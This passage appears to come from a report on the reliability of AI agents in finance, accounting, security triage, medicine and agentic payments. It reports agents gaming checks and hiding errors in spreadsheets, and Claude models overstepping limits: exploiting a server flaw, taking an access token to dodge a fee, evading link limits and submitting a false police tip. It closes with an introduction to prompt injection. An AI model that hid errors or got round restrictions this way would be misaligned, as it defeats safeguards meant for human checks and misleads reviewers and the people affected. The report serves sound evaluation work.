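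These are shares of failures, so the 85 percent does not mean that stronger agents misread more. Suppose a weaker agent has 99 failures, 52 from misreading or poor judgement and 47 from building or delivery. If a better agent still has the first 52 but cuts the other 47 to eight, misreading and poor judgement will account for about 87 percent of its failures. Poeltl and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which the stronger agents made far fewer errors in building and delivering workbooks but no fewer errors of reading and judgement. The comparison may undercount the weaker agents' misreadings, though, because a workbook with blank answers can hide a misreading that would have shown up had the agent finished.

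The change has benefits for reviewers, but it can also make errors harder to notice. A cell that displays #NAME? is obviously broken, whereas a payroll figure that is double the correct amount adds up correctly and produces no error message. To catch it, the reviewer has to reread the instructions or know roughly what the company pays its staff.

Many workbooks also contained checks that could not fail. In one, the agent set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that it lay between the lowest and highest of those years, as an average always does. In another, the summary cell counted only the checks that displayed "FAIL", so it still showed "OK" when a check broke and displayed #VALUE!. Poeltl and colleagues saw summary cells show "OK" despite broken checks in dozens of workbooks. This is worse than having no summary cell, because it gives the reviewer a reason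 to stop looking for errors.

An earlier benchmark, also called *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), gave agents 25 tasks, such as modelling a merger or a debt-financed takeover. Agents hid problems more directly here, often inserting implausible, invented values to make balance sheets balance. One agent built a workaround in about 88 hidden rows with white text.

Krumdick and colleagues also had human experts do ten of the tasks. The experts and models look fairly close when judged by average score. The experts scored 77.2 percent, compared with 70.9 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 61.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 beat the human on three of the ten tasks. Weak judgement is not unique to models, since the experts lost marks mainly on judgement, for example by assuming without much justification that a cost would stay at a fixed share of sales.

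The difference in usable work was larger. The graders thought one of the ten human-built financial models would be quicker to rebuild than to repair, compared with two of GPT-5.4's and six of Opus 4.6's. A person took 18.3 hours per task on average, and grading took more than 2.5 hours. At those rates, reviewing ten GPT-5.4 models and rebuilding two takes about 62 hours, plus repairs to the other eight, against 183 hours for doing all ten by hand. With Opus 4.6, review and rebuilding take about 135 hours before any repairs, so most of the saving could disappear. Both language models are several generations old, but the same calculation applies to any agent. It assumes the reviewer can tell which financial models to rebuild.

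A second language model may not help much with that. Krumdick and colleagues used one to grade the same work with a detailed scoring guide, and it consistently gave the agents higher marks than the human experts did.

### Closing a company's books

Accounting is a useful comparison because it has more settled rules than valuation. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 month-end accounting tasks, such as reconciling two records or posting invoices. The tasks are set in ten invented companies, each with its own accounting system and files. Claude Fable 5 had the best score, meeting 56.4 percent of the grading criteria on average. For 93 of the 160 tasks, no model produced a full solution in any attempt.

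In a public sample task, a law firm needs to check the costs it has paid on behalf of clients. If a client will repay a cost, the firm should record it as an advance, which is an asset, rather than as its own expense. The model Muse Spark 1.1 compared the firm's list of advances with its main accounts. Both showed a balance of zero, and the model concluded that the accounts needed no adjustment. But the firm had wrongly recorded $23,500 in contract attorney fees as an expense instead of an advance, an error that comparing the two balances could not reveal.

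The model had found the bills for those fees but had not opened the document that showed how to treat them. Partway through, it raised the possibility that the firm had misclassified similar costs in two other cases, but it did not do so for the case it was working on. Its final answer listed several balances that agreed and corrected the labels on three transactions worth $2,950. The answer met 11 of the 24 criteria, though an owner reading it would probably think someone had gone through the accounts carefully.

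Benchek and colleagues used a language model to classify the errors in 74 poor attempts by the three best models. Between 59 and 79 percent of each model's failures were errors of reasoning, and none came from misusing a tool. Often the model found the right documents and calculated the right intermediate figures, then applied them on the wrong basis. In one case, Claude Fable 5 mistook a report by a charity's programme director for the donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the charity was not yet free to spend. The percentages are rough because each model had only 22 to 28 failures, but they fit the pattern in the spreadsheets.

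Models are also slow to abandon a mistake. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026) describes a test with 80 questions about real spreadsheets and documents. In 57 percent of the failed attempts it classified, the model chose a wrong source or interpretation early and defended it to the end. Asking such a model whether it is sure may only lead it to justify the mistake at greater length.

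### Right once and right every time

Benchek and colleagues ran every task eight times with each model and reported two measures. Pass@8 is the share of tasks that a model gets completely right at least once, and pass^8 is the share it gets completely right all eight times.

The chances of success multiply across repeated attempts, as they do across the steps of a task. If a model has a 90 percent chance of completing any task correctly and its attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts (Pass@8) is close to 100 percent, but its chance of succeeding all eight times (Pass^8) is about 43 percent.

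A firm closes its books every month, so the stricter measure is closer to what it needs. An agent that gets seven months out of eight right leaves one set of accounts wrong, and the firm has to check all eight to find it. Each month's closing balances are also the next month's opening balances, so the error may spread before anyone notices. A high average score is little reassurance, because one wrong entry out of 14 can still produce the wrong tax bill.

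In APEX-Accounting, Muse Spark 1.1 had the highest Pass@8, solving 21.5 percent of tasks at least once in eight attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest Pass^8, solving 2.6 percent, or about four of the 160 tasks, in all eight attempts. Inconsistency only partly explains the low Pass^8, since even the best models never solved most of the tasks. Benchek and colleagues chose companies because three earlier models had done badly on their tasks, and a model fails a task if it misses a single criterion.

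Inconsistency is easier to see in tests where models usually succeed at least once. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) had models carry out 507 business tasks 20 times each. *CoworkerBench* (2026) gave agents up to three attempts at each of its everyday office tasks.

| Test | Model | Attempts per task | Right at least once | Right every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 5 | 81% | 41% |
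| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | Kimi K3 | 20 | 94% | 18% |
| *CoworkerBench* | GPT-6.2 Astra | 3 | 84% | 50% |

The rows are not a ranking, because being right 20 times is harder than being right three times. Some models are also much more consistent than others, so a firm that chooses by single attempts alone can pass over a reliable one. In the 20-attempt test, GPT-6 Astra came fifth on single attempts, with 58 percent, but it was one of the two most reliable models, completing 47 percent of the tasks all 20 times.

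Failures also cluster on particular tasks when runs are repeated. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of finance work for construction companies, DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded on 67 percent of single attempts and on all five attempts for 38 percent of the tasks. If every task had been equally hard and every attempt independent, it would have succeeded all five times on only about 14 percent. A firm that repeats its own tasks often enough can learn which ones its agent handles reliably.

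Other failures occur in some runs of a task but not in others. Mercor (2026), which built APEX-Accounting, describes models that looked up the necessary information in one run of a task but did not search for it in another. A failed run can also do more harm than leaving the work unfinished. GPT-6.2 Astra solved 32 of the CoworkerBench tasks on some attempts but not others, and in half of these tasks, a failed attempt included an action that the task prohibited. In one case, agents made an advertiser an offer that nobody had approved.

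Agreement between two runs of an agent does not show that the result is correct, because the agent may misread an instruction the same way both times. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) found that financial agents repeated their decision 94 to 95 percent of the time, but repeated the same steps, with the same inputs and results, only 45 to 52 percent of the time. Reaching the same decision by different steps can be harmless, or even reassuring, but some of the repeated decisions conflicted with the rules of the test. Pass^8 avoids this problem because it compares each answer with a known solution, which a firm does not have when it closes its real books.

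### Scores of newer models

Models have improved since these papers came out. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* reports APEX-Accounting scores of 71.5 percent for Gemini 4 Argon, 70.7 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 70.4 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. Part of the 15-point rise since July may come from a change in the test, which now has 100 tasks instead of 160. Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* reports scores of 76.7 percent for Claude Fable 5.1 and 71.7 percent for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra passed only 16 percent of the tasks in MBABench-2.0, which has a much stricter rule for passing.

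Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* reports that even the best models fully complete only a small share of its tasks on the first try. A typical task has about 15 criteria. An agent that scores 71.5 percent misses about four of them on average, and the accountant who receives its work does not know which ones.

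## Errors of judgement in security, medicine, credit and crises

Some high-stakes work consists of thousands of short decisions, such as whether a login is an attack, a patient needs a specialist or a borrower will repay. These decisions are separate, unlike the many connected steps in valuing a company or closing its books. A model that sorts such cases can make two kinds of error: a false alarm, when it flags a harmless case, and a miss, when it passes a real problem as harmless.

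Misses and false alarms rarely do equal harm. If a lender uses a model to spot applicants who will default, each miss is a loan that goes bad, which the lender discovers within a few years. Each false alarm turns away somebody who would have repaid, but the lender can't observe repayments on a loan it didn't make, so if it judges the model by its own accounts, it will only notice the misses.

### Why most alarms are false when problems are rare

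Suppose a firm's security software raises 10,000 alerts, of which 20 are real attacks. A model that catches 95 percent of attacks flags 19 of the 20. If it also wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 9,980 alerts, the firm's analysts receive about 200 false alarms as well, and only about 9 percent of the alerts they see are real.

The model is still useful because it leaves analysts 219 alerts to read instead of 10,000. But one attack is among the alerts that nobody will read, and analysts who find nothing in ten out of eleven alerts may start to skim. The model would have to cut its false alarms from 2 percent of harmless alerts to about 0.2 percent for half of the flagged alerts to be real.

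The share of real alerts is low mostly because of the base rate, the proportion of all cases that are real problems. If 225 of 1,247 alerts were attacks, a model with the same error rates would flag about 234, and 91 percent of those would be real. A test with many attacks can therefore make a model look far more precise than it will be at a firm where attacks are rare.

### Sorting security alerts

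In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) used the same mix of 1,247 alerts, taken from four days of recorded network activity. They gave OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-4.1 tools to search the surrounding logs and tried five common ways of organising its work. Some had the model decide after a few searches, while others took a vote among several attempts or had the model review its own decision.

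All five set-ups missed at least 40.4 percent of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70.2 percent. The simplest and cheapest one did best. Its published scores imply that it raised only one false alarm, so nearly all its errors were missed attack alerts.

Many of the missed attacks followed a search that found nothing. In one set-up, the model dismissed 98.6 percent of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, and 30.3 percent when at least one search returned something. An empty result may only mean that the model searched the wrong hour or the wrong machine. Reviewing its own decisions made the model less accurate. In one set-up, it changed 95 decisions on review, 16 from wrong to right and 79 from right to wrong.

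Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a system that splits the work between several instances of the model. One investigates and commits to a decision, another challenges that decision without seeing the reasoning behind it, and a third makes the final decision. The third needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than the other set-ups did. AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1 percent) and raised about 12 false alarms.

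The challenge and the final decision probably did little to prevent misses. On the full set of alerts, the final decision overturned the investigator 31 times, each time removing a false alarm. In a smaller test with 300 alerts, the investigator alone caught as many attacks as the whole system. Most of the reduction in misses therefore seems to come from how the investigator gathered evidence.

The alerts were also unusually easy to separate. Two rules about failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that flagged only those two rules would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms, which is better than AIDA on both counts. Nobody could have known to write that filter without first seeing which alerts were attacks, and on a real network many failed web requests are harmless. Still, the easy separation is a reason to doubt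 that AIDA would miss only 3.1 percent of attack alerts elsewhere. In a second scenario from the same collection, AIDA caught 19 of 20.

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested other models on 100 alerts, half of them real. The table compares the two tests, and its last column applies each system's error rates to the example of 20 attacks in 10,000 alerts.

| System | Attacks missed | False alarms | Share of flagged alerts that would be real |
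|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, simplest set-up | 91 of 225 (40%) | 1 of 1,022 (0.1%) | about 55% |
| GPT-4.1 in AIDA | 7 of 225 (3%) | 12 of 1,022 (1.2%) | about 14% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0 of 50 | 4 of 50 (8%) | about 2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7 of 50 (14%) | 18 of 50 (36%) | about 0.5% |

With these error rates, Claude would send the analysts about 800 false alarms along with the 20 attacks, even though its accuracy is 96 percent. Small tests are also a poor way to measure rare errors. GPT-5 raised no false alarms on 30 harmless alerts in a second data set, but a model that wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless alerts would get the same result about one time in five.

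Newer models can also miss many attacks. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated the computer systems of a company like Google and had Gemini models review the alerts. Gemini 4 cut false alarms from 32.7 a day to 3.3. But it also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks that the earlier software had detected, so no analyst would have heard of them. A smaller Gemini model closed every alert for 17 of the 39.

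Training can push a model towards closing security alerts. Canale trained a small open model with a scoring rule that gave 1 point for closing a false alarm and 0 for passing it to an analyst. For a real attack, the rule gave −1 for closing the alert and 0.5 for passing it on. If an alert has probability *p* of being an attack, closing it earns 1 − 2*p* on average and passing it on earns 0.5*p*. Closing scores better whenever *p* is below 0.4, so the rule favours closing even an alert with a 39 percent chance of being an attack.

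Before this training, the model closed 36 percent of the alerts for types of attack that it had not seen. After training, it closed between 43 and 86 percent across six runs. Canale suggests that the model learned to follow the scoring rule, but could not test this directly because the trained models stated the same confidence, 0.9, in every answer. Making the penalty for closing an attack five times as large gave mixed results.

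A firm can partly choose the balance between the two errors. In *Escalate or Close*, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) tested "decision models" on requests to websites. These models answer a fixed question with a probability instead of text. Two of them, Jev and Clef, caught at least 97.6 percent of every type of attack when false alarms were limited to 5 percent of harmless requests. On a site with a million harmless requests a day, that limit allows 50,000 false alarms. With a limit of 0.1 percent, or 1,000 a day, Jev caught 82 to 97 percent of attacks, depending on the type, and Clef caught 68 to 91 percent.

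Jev also flagged 37 percent of harmless requests that had the form of a known attack. It seems to respond partly to that form, which would help it detect familiar attacks but hurt customers whose ordinary requests resemble them.

None of these studies had human analysts sort the same alerts, so they can't show whether a firm would do better with people.

### Reporting software flaws

Curl is a program for transferring data that runs in billions of installations. In 2025 and early 2026, the project received so many worthless AI-written reports of security flaws that it stopped paying rewards for security reports. One report described a crash in a function that did not exist.

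The reports then improved quickly. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* in April that almost every report now involved AI and that 15 to 16 percent identified real vulnerabilities. That share is at least as high as in 2024, before AI reports became common. Most reports still did not identify a real vulnerability, but this was also true of reports from people. The larger change was in the number of reports, which had roughly doubled since 2025.

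When an AI security scan raises a false alarm, it has often found a real bug but misjudged the danger. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg describes 45 findings from one AI scan. Five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs with no security consequences, three were not bugs at all, and one recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg also distinguishes finding bugs from understanding their security context, and says that each report takes the curl project hours to days to assess.

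Someone has to sort the findings that AI tools produce. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Older tools also produce findings that need sorting. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) reports that a conventional scanner produced 6,345 warnings about one type of flaw in a single project, and that an estimated 76 percent were false.

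A high rate of false alarms can be acceptable if one of the real findings is important enough. In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two flaws that had existed for decades. In *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, Sabin (2026) reports that an attacker could have used the flaws to take over a web server without a password, and that researchers found them partly with an OpenAI model.

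Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that people already knew about one of the two flaws, which had come up during an outside audit in 2024. The PHP developers couldn't agree on a fix that wouldn't break other software, and nobody knew of a way to use the flaw to run code on a server, so the work stalled. In 2026, reviewers using tools from Anthropic and OpenAI showed what an attacker could do with it, and fixing it became the security team's top priority. The developers' error was also one of judgement, because they knew about the flaw but not how serious it was.

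Researchers can't tell from the PHP case how often models miss flaws. They can count false alarms by checking each report, but counting misses requires a complete list of the program's flaws, which nobody has for real software.

### Answers that depend on how someone asks

A model may also give different answers to the same case. In Canale's test, the smaller Gemini model gave the same verdict on all 169 alerts when asked again, while Gemini 4 sometimes gave a different one at the same settings. Kisielewicz and colleagues found that Clef gave identical answers when questions were repeated but Jev did not. They also cite a study in which swapping "yes" and "no" flipped about half of Jev's answers.

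A model that always gives the same answer to the same question can still change its advice when the question is reworded. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with samples of Americans on moral dilemmas. Most of the models leaned towards answering "no", whatever the question. Such a model might answer "no" both when asked whether to keep a patient on a drug and when asked whether to stop it, and a user who asks only one of these questions has no way to notice the contradiction.

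The models were also more prone than the people to omission bias, the preference for doing nothing even when acting would have better results. Cheung and colleagues compared versions of a model before and after the training that turns it into a chatbot, and concluded that the bias probably came from this training rather than from copying human writing.

### Ordering too much and too little

The clearest comparison between the biases of models and people comes from the newsvendor problem, a standard exercise in stock control. A seller has to order newspapers before knowing how many customers will want one, and unsold copies are worthless. In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) gave three models this problem in runs of 15 rounds, telling them the result of each round before the next.

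Each copy sold for 12 francs. If a copy costs 3 francs, one more is worth ordering when its chance of selling is above 25 percent, since 12 × 0.25 = 3. Demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300, so the best order is 225. If a copy costs 9 francs, the chance must be above 75 percent, and the best order is 75. In general, for price *p* and cost *c*, the best order is the quantity that demand has a (*p* − *c*)/*p* chance of not exceeding.

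Like people, the models tended to order too little when the profit margin was high and too much when it was low, so their orders were too close to the average demand of about 150.

| | Average order, high margin (best: 225) | Average order, low margin (best: 75) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 |
| People, in an earlier experiment | 177 | 134 |

At the low margin, this error turns a profit into a loss. On average, an order of 75 earns about 114 francs a round and an order of 134 earns about 46, but an order of 175 loses about 84.

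Liu and colleagues stress that GPT-4 ordered 100 copies too many at the low margin, 70 percent more than people's excess of 59. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because GPT-4 did much worse than people only when the high-margin product came first. The human figure of 134 copies ordered appears to come only from people who started with that product. Another table in the paper implies that people who started with the low-margin product ordered about 171 copies of it, almost the same as GPT-4's 172 in the same sequence.

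The sequence of the products also affected the models' orders. The same table implies that GPT-4o ordered about 158 copies of the low-margin product when it came first and about 179 when it came after the high-margin one, even though the price, cost and range of demand were the same.

The models' reactions to the previous round are better evidence of amplification. Each round's demand was random, so the last result did not help predict the next one. After their largest errors, people left their order unchanged in 59 to 72 percent of cases, while GPT-4o moved its order towards the latest demand in 83 to 100 percent.

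The models did much better when given the formula. In one experiment with the formula, Liu and colleagues also raised demand so that every order would make a profit. GPT-4o then came within two copies of the best order on average, and GPT-4 within 15. GPT-4 sometimes calculated the right quantity and then changed it to manage a risk that did not exist. Liu and colleagues conclude that such biases come from the models' architecture. But most of the error disappeared for the two GPT models, which suggests a firm could avoid it by having ordinary software calculate the order.

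All three models are old. CUHK Business School's *Does smarter AI generate more human errors?* reports that, according to Chen, biases persist in newer models, sometimes for different reasons, but it gives no figures.

### Omissions in medical advice

A preference for doing nothing could be dangerous in medicine, where failing to order a test can harm a patient as much as prescribing the wrong drug. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu et al., 2025) tested 31 models on 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Medical experts rated more than 4,000 possible actions as helpful or harmful, and the researchers compared each model's recommendations with these ratings.

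The weakest models risked severe harm in about 22 percent of cases. Omissions, such as not recommending a test that the patient needed, made up about 77 percent of the harmful errors across the models. This doesn't prove that the models have the omission bias Cheung and colleagues describe, since gaps in medical knowledge would also cause omissions.

A model's omissions are hard for patients to catch. A patient can ask a pharmacist about a drug that the model recommends, but won't know to ask about a test that it leaves out. A doctor has a better chance of noticing the omission, although wrong advice from a model can also mislead doctors.

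The best models scored about ten percentage points higher on safety than generalist doctors did on the same cases. So the study suggests that although the models make serious errors, some of them make fewer than the doctors a patient might otherwise see. The comparison covers written cases, where somebody has already examined the patient and decided which facts to record, whereas a chatbot that talks to patients directly has to get those facts itself.

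### Simulated military crises

Models sometimes favour action over inaction. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024), models played the leaders of eight invented countries, which could negotiate, arm themselves or attack. All five models tested escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

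Those models are now long out of date. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a similar experiment in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, smaller weapons meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the 21 games. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare. No model gave in to its opponent, though some reduced their level of violence.

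Experiments like these can show how a model behaves under stated conditions, and whether a deadline or a different opponent changes its choices. They can also reveal behaviour that a government would want to know about before using a model for advice. Payne points out that earlier researchers on AI and nuclear strategy had to theorise about how such systems would reason, because there was no record of them making these decisions.

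But the 95 percent figure doesn't measure how often a model would recommend nuclear weapons in a real crisis. A game's designer chooses the countries, the possible moves and what counts as winning, and any of these can make escalation more attractive. The models may also treat the game as fiction, and much fiction about nuclear crises ends in war. People also behave differently in games than in real crises. Neither study had people play the same games, so it's unclear how much of the escalation comes from the models and how much from the rules.

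Crisis decisions also have no agreed correct answer. Experts can disagree about whether a threat was reckless or prudent, whereas a security alert is either an attack or it isn't. People also disagree about how to interpret the wording of a model's advice. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, Nias, Aryal and colleagues had people rate 240 model answers, some of them about whether a ship should engage or withdraw. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement was 0.23 for how actionable the advice was and only 0.04 for how uncertain it seemed. An officer and a colleague could read the same recommendation and form quite different ideas of how sure the model was.

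### Forecasting against people

Forecasting is a fairer test of judgement about the world, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. Forecasters asked about elections, wars or prices can't look up the answer and must weigh incomplete evidence. AFP (2026) reports in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that in September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI system had won it before.

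Professional forecasters still do about as well as the best AI systems. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared teams of ten professionals and the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap small enough that it could be due to chance. In spring 2025, they had led by about 20 points.

These results are evidence against the idea that models can't exercise judgement, but they don't imply that the same models would sort alerts or patients well. A forecasting contest averages scores over many questions, so good answers can make up for a bad one, and systems submit probabilities instead of decisions. A hospital or security team has to turn each probability into an action. If a hospital sends home every patient with less than a 5 percent chance of a heart attack, some of those patients will still have one, even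 if the model's probabilities are accurate.

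## Wrong payments, unwanted actions and planted instructions

A model that can pay, send, delete or submit acts on its own answer, so an error may take effect before anyone has read it. A wrong forecast, by contrast, does no harm until somebody acts on it. In the invoice example, the owner can correct a wrong account number in seconds if the assistant has only drafted the payment, but has to ask a stranger to return 18,400 euros if the assistant has already sent it.

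Some actions are easier to undo than others. A firm that keeps backups can restore a deleted file, and a bank may be able to recall a transfer if the owner calls quickly. But nobody can take back an email that the recipient has read, and a cryptocurrency payment is normally final once the network has recorded it. How soon someone notices also matters. In one incident from 2026, the recipient of a mistaken payment sold it within about fifteen minutes. In another, a company took 72 days to discover that its model had sent the police a false message.

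### A trading agent that gave away its tokens

In February 2026, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, set up an agent called Lobstar Wilde to trade cryptocurrency. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reconstructs what happened, partly from an account Pash published afterwards. Pash gave the agent $50,000 in Solana (SOL) to turn into $1 million, and told it to make no mistakes. The agent also had its own account on the social network X. Strangers soon created a token named after the agent, $LOBSTAR, and gave the agent 5 percent of the supply. The agent began regularly sending small amounts of $LOBSTAR to people who asked for help.

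One user asked for 4 SOL, then worth a little over $300, to treat an uncle who had supposedly caught tetanus from a lobster. The agent tried to send about that much in $LOBSTAR, but sent all of its roughly 52 million tokens, worth about $441,000 on paper. Pash described the sequence as follows.

1. The agent's session crashed because the name of a tool was longer than the software allowed.
2. The crash prevented the software from saving what the agent had recently learned.
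3. Pash started a new session. The agent still had its long-term notes, which were in files, but it had lost the earlier conversation, and with it any knowledge that it already held a large number of tokens.
4. It bought a small amount of $LOBSTAR to give away, then checked its balance.
5. It saw 52 million tokens, took them for the purchase it had just made, and sent them all.

A person who had just spent about $300 and found $441,000 in the account would probably have stopped to ask why. The software did not compare the two amounts, although the payment was about 1,400 times too large. A simple limit on transfer size would have blocked it. Pash had deliberately put little effort into guardrails and had advised developers to shape an agent's personality and motives instead of telling it what not to do.

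Another X user suggested instead that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens and misplaced the decimal point by three places, according to the cryptocurrency site HODL FM. Pash's account fits the facts better, because the transfer emptied the agent's $LOBSTAR balance, and a three-place slip would have matched that balance only by coincidence.

Either way, the man's request for a small donation was clear. The agent identified the request correctly but got the amount wrong, so clearer wording would not have helped. *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident database, instead attributes the loss to the agent misinterpreting the request.

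The agent's public admission contained another error. According to COIN360, another cryptocurrency site, the agent wrote that it had tried to send "four dollars", when the man had asked for 4 SOL. The agent also put the loss at a quarter of a million dollars, well below SolanaFloor's figure.

Neither figure measures the loss well, since the recipient got only about $40,000 for the tokens, probably because there were too few buyers for so many at once. The publicity then drove up trading in $LOBSTAR, which earned the agent fees, and the agent's wallet reportedly held more than $300,000 by the end of the weekend. A firm that pays the wrong supplier can't expect to recover its money that way.

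### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions that Claude models took on real websites. In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

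On 18 July, the model reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, with a form for sending tips to the police. It wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the website contained no description. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. The same text would have been harmless on a practice copy of the website. The failure was that the model could reach a live form and nothing checked the message before it went out. Anthropic's list of prohibitions was sensible, but such a list covers only what its writer thought of. If Anthropic had allowed the model only to read pages, the company would not have needed to think of tip forms.

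The tip did little direct harm. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and that it had never reached investigators. So the only safeguard that worked was the website's, not Anthropic's. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police in early October, a delay the police called unacceptable.

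### Working around an obstacle

In most of the other cases Anthropic described, the model got past a restriction. Claude Mythos Preview needed a tool on a university's website for a scientific analysis and couldn't reach it, so it exploited a flaw in the university's software to run commands on the server. Claude Mythos 5 was helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project when it took an access token, or digital key, from a state agency's public web page. It used the token to query a database without paying the agency's fee. In other cases, models used link-shortening services to get around limits on which pages they could open.

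Fortune reports that a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, describes what seems to be the same incident, in which agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department after practice versions of the site failed to load.

Anthropic calls this behaviour "persistence". A research assistant who found that a database charged a fee would normally ask whether the project could pay it, but the model treated the fee as a technical problem. The incentive may resemble the one that encourages guessing. If a test gives credit only for finished tasks, a model gains nothing by stopping to report that it is stuck. This explanation would also fit Wan and colleagues' earlier finding that failing agents rarely ask for help.

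It's hard to tell how common such workarounds are. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic investigated its own models and did not publish the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred. Other figures vary enormously with the setting:

- *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial digest of an Anthropic safety document, gives a rate from Anthropic's monitoring. Models circumvented a restriction in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions, meaning individual pieces of output.
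- The same digest gives much higher rates for tests in which evaluators wrote the beginning of the model's response for it. In these tests of programming work, Claude Mythos Preview behaved destructively 18 to 25 percent of the time, compared with 40 to 48 percent for the older Claude Opus 4.6.
- Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a British government test. The test asked the model to extract protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and some safeguards off.

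A firm's assistant is not trying to break into a network, so the rate of nine in 43 is a poor guide to how it would behave when paying invoices. But even the lowest rate could lead to many circumvented restrictions, because an agent may produce dozens of completions in one task. A rate of 0.01 percent would mean 100 circumvented restrictions in every million completions.

Anthropic has acknowledged that training alone does not yet prevent this behaviour. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that monitors for attempts to break out of a test and blocks them before the tool call runs.

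### Four causes of unwanted actions

The incidents have four main causes, which would also apply to the invoice assistant.

| Cause | How it could look in the invoice example | Closest real case |
|---|---|---|
| Misread or unclear request | The owner asks the assistant to "deal with" an invoice, meaning check it, and the assistant pays it | The false police tip |
| Wrong amount or target | The assistant pays 184,000 euros instead of 18,400 | Lobstar Wilde |
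| Permissions that are too wide | An assistant that only needs to read the accounts can also send payments | Agents that log in with a bank customer's password |
| Working around an obstacle | The bank refuses payments above 10,000 euros, so the assistant sends two of 9,200 | The database fee |

An incident can have more than one cause. The false tip happened because the request was unclear and the model could submit forms, and changing either would have prevented it.

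A wrong amount is the easiest of these errors for ordinary software to catch, because the software can compare the payment with the invoice. Duplicate payments are harder to catch. Suppose the assistant sends a payment and the connection fails before the bank's confirmation arrives. The bank may already have received the request, so trying again could pay the supplier twice, but without a second attempt the supplier may go unpaid. The assistant needs to check the account's recent payments before deciding whether to retry, and a model may skip that step.

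Wide permissions increase the harm a model's errors can do, though they don't make errors more likely. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that large American banks had found AI agents operating inside customers' accounts on the customers' behalf. The customers had usually given the agents their login details, which most banks forbid. An agent with a customer's password can do whatever the customer can do online, even if its job is only to add up the month's spending. Most banks have allowed or are moving towards read-only access, which lets an agent see the balance but not move money.

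Mills's sources said some agents also appeared to do things their users had not asked for. This claim is uncertain because the sources were anonymous, Morgan Stanley said it had not seen "rogue" agents on its platforms, and banks often can't tell whether a person or an agent is using an account, let alone what the customer told the agent to do.

Obstacles are a particular problem because they are often safeguards. A bank limits payments to 10,000 euros so that someone checks larger ones. An assistant that pays an 18,400-euro invoice in two parts avoids that check, even though it breaks no technical rule and accurately reports that it paid the invoice.

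### Why models follow planted instructions

Prompt injection, unlike the incidents described so far, is a deliberate attempt to make a model do something harmful. An attacker places text in a web page, message or file, and a model that reads it treats it as an instruction. For example, an email to the firm might contain a sentence addressed to the assistant, asking for something the owner never requested.

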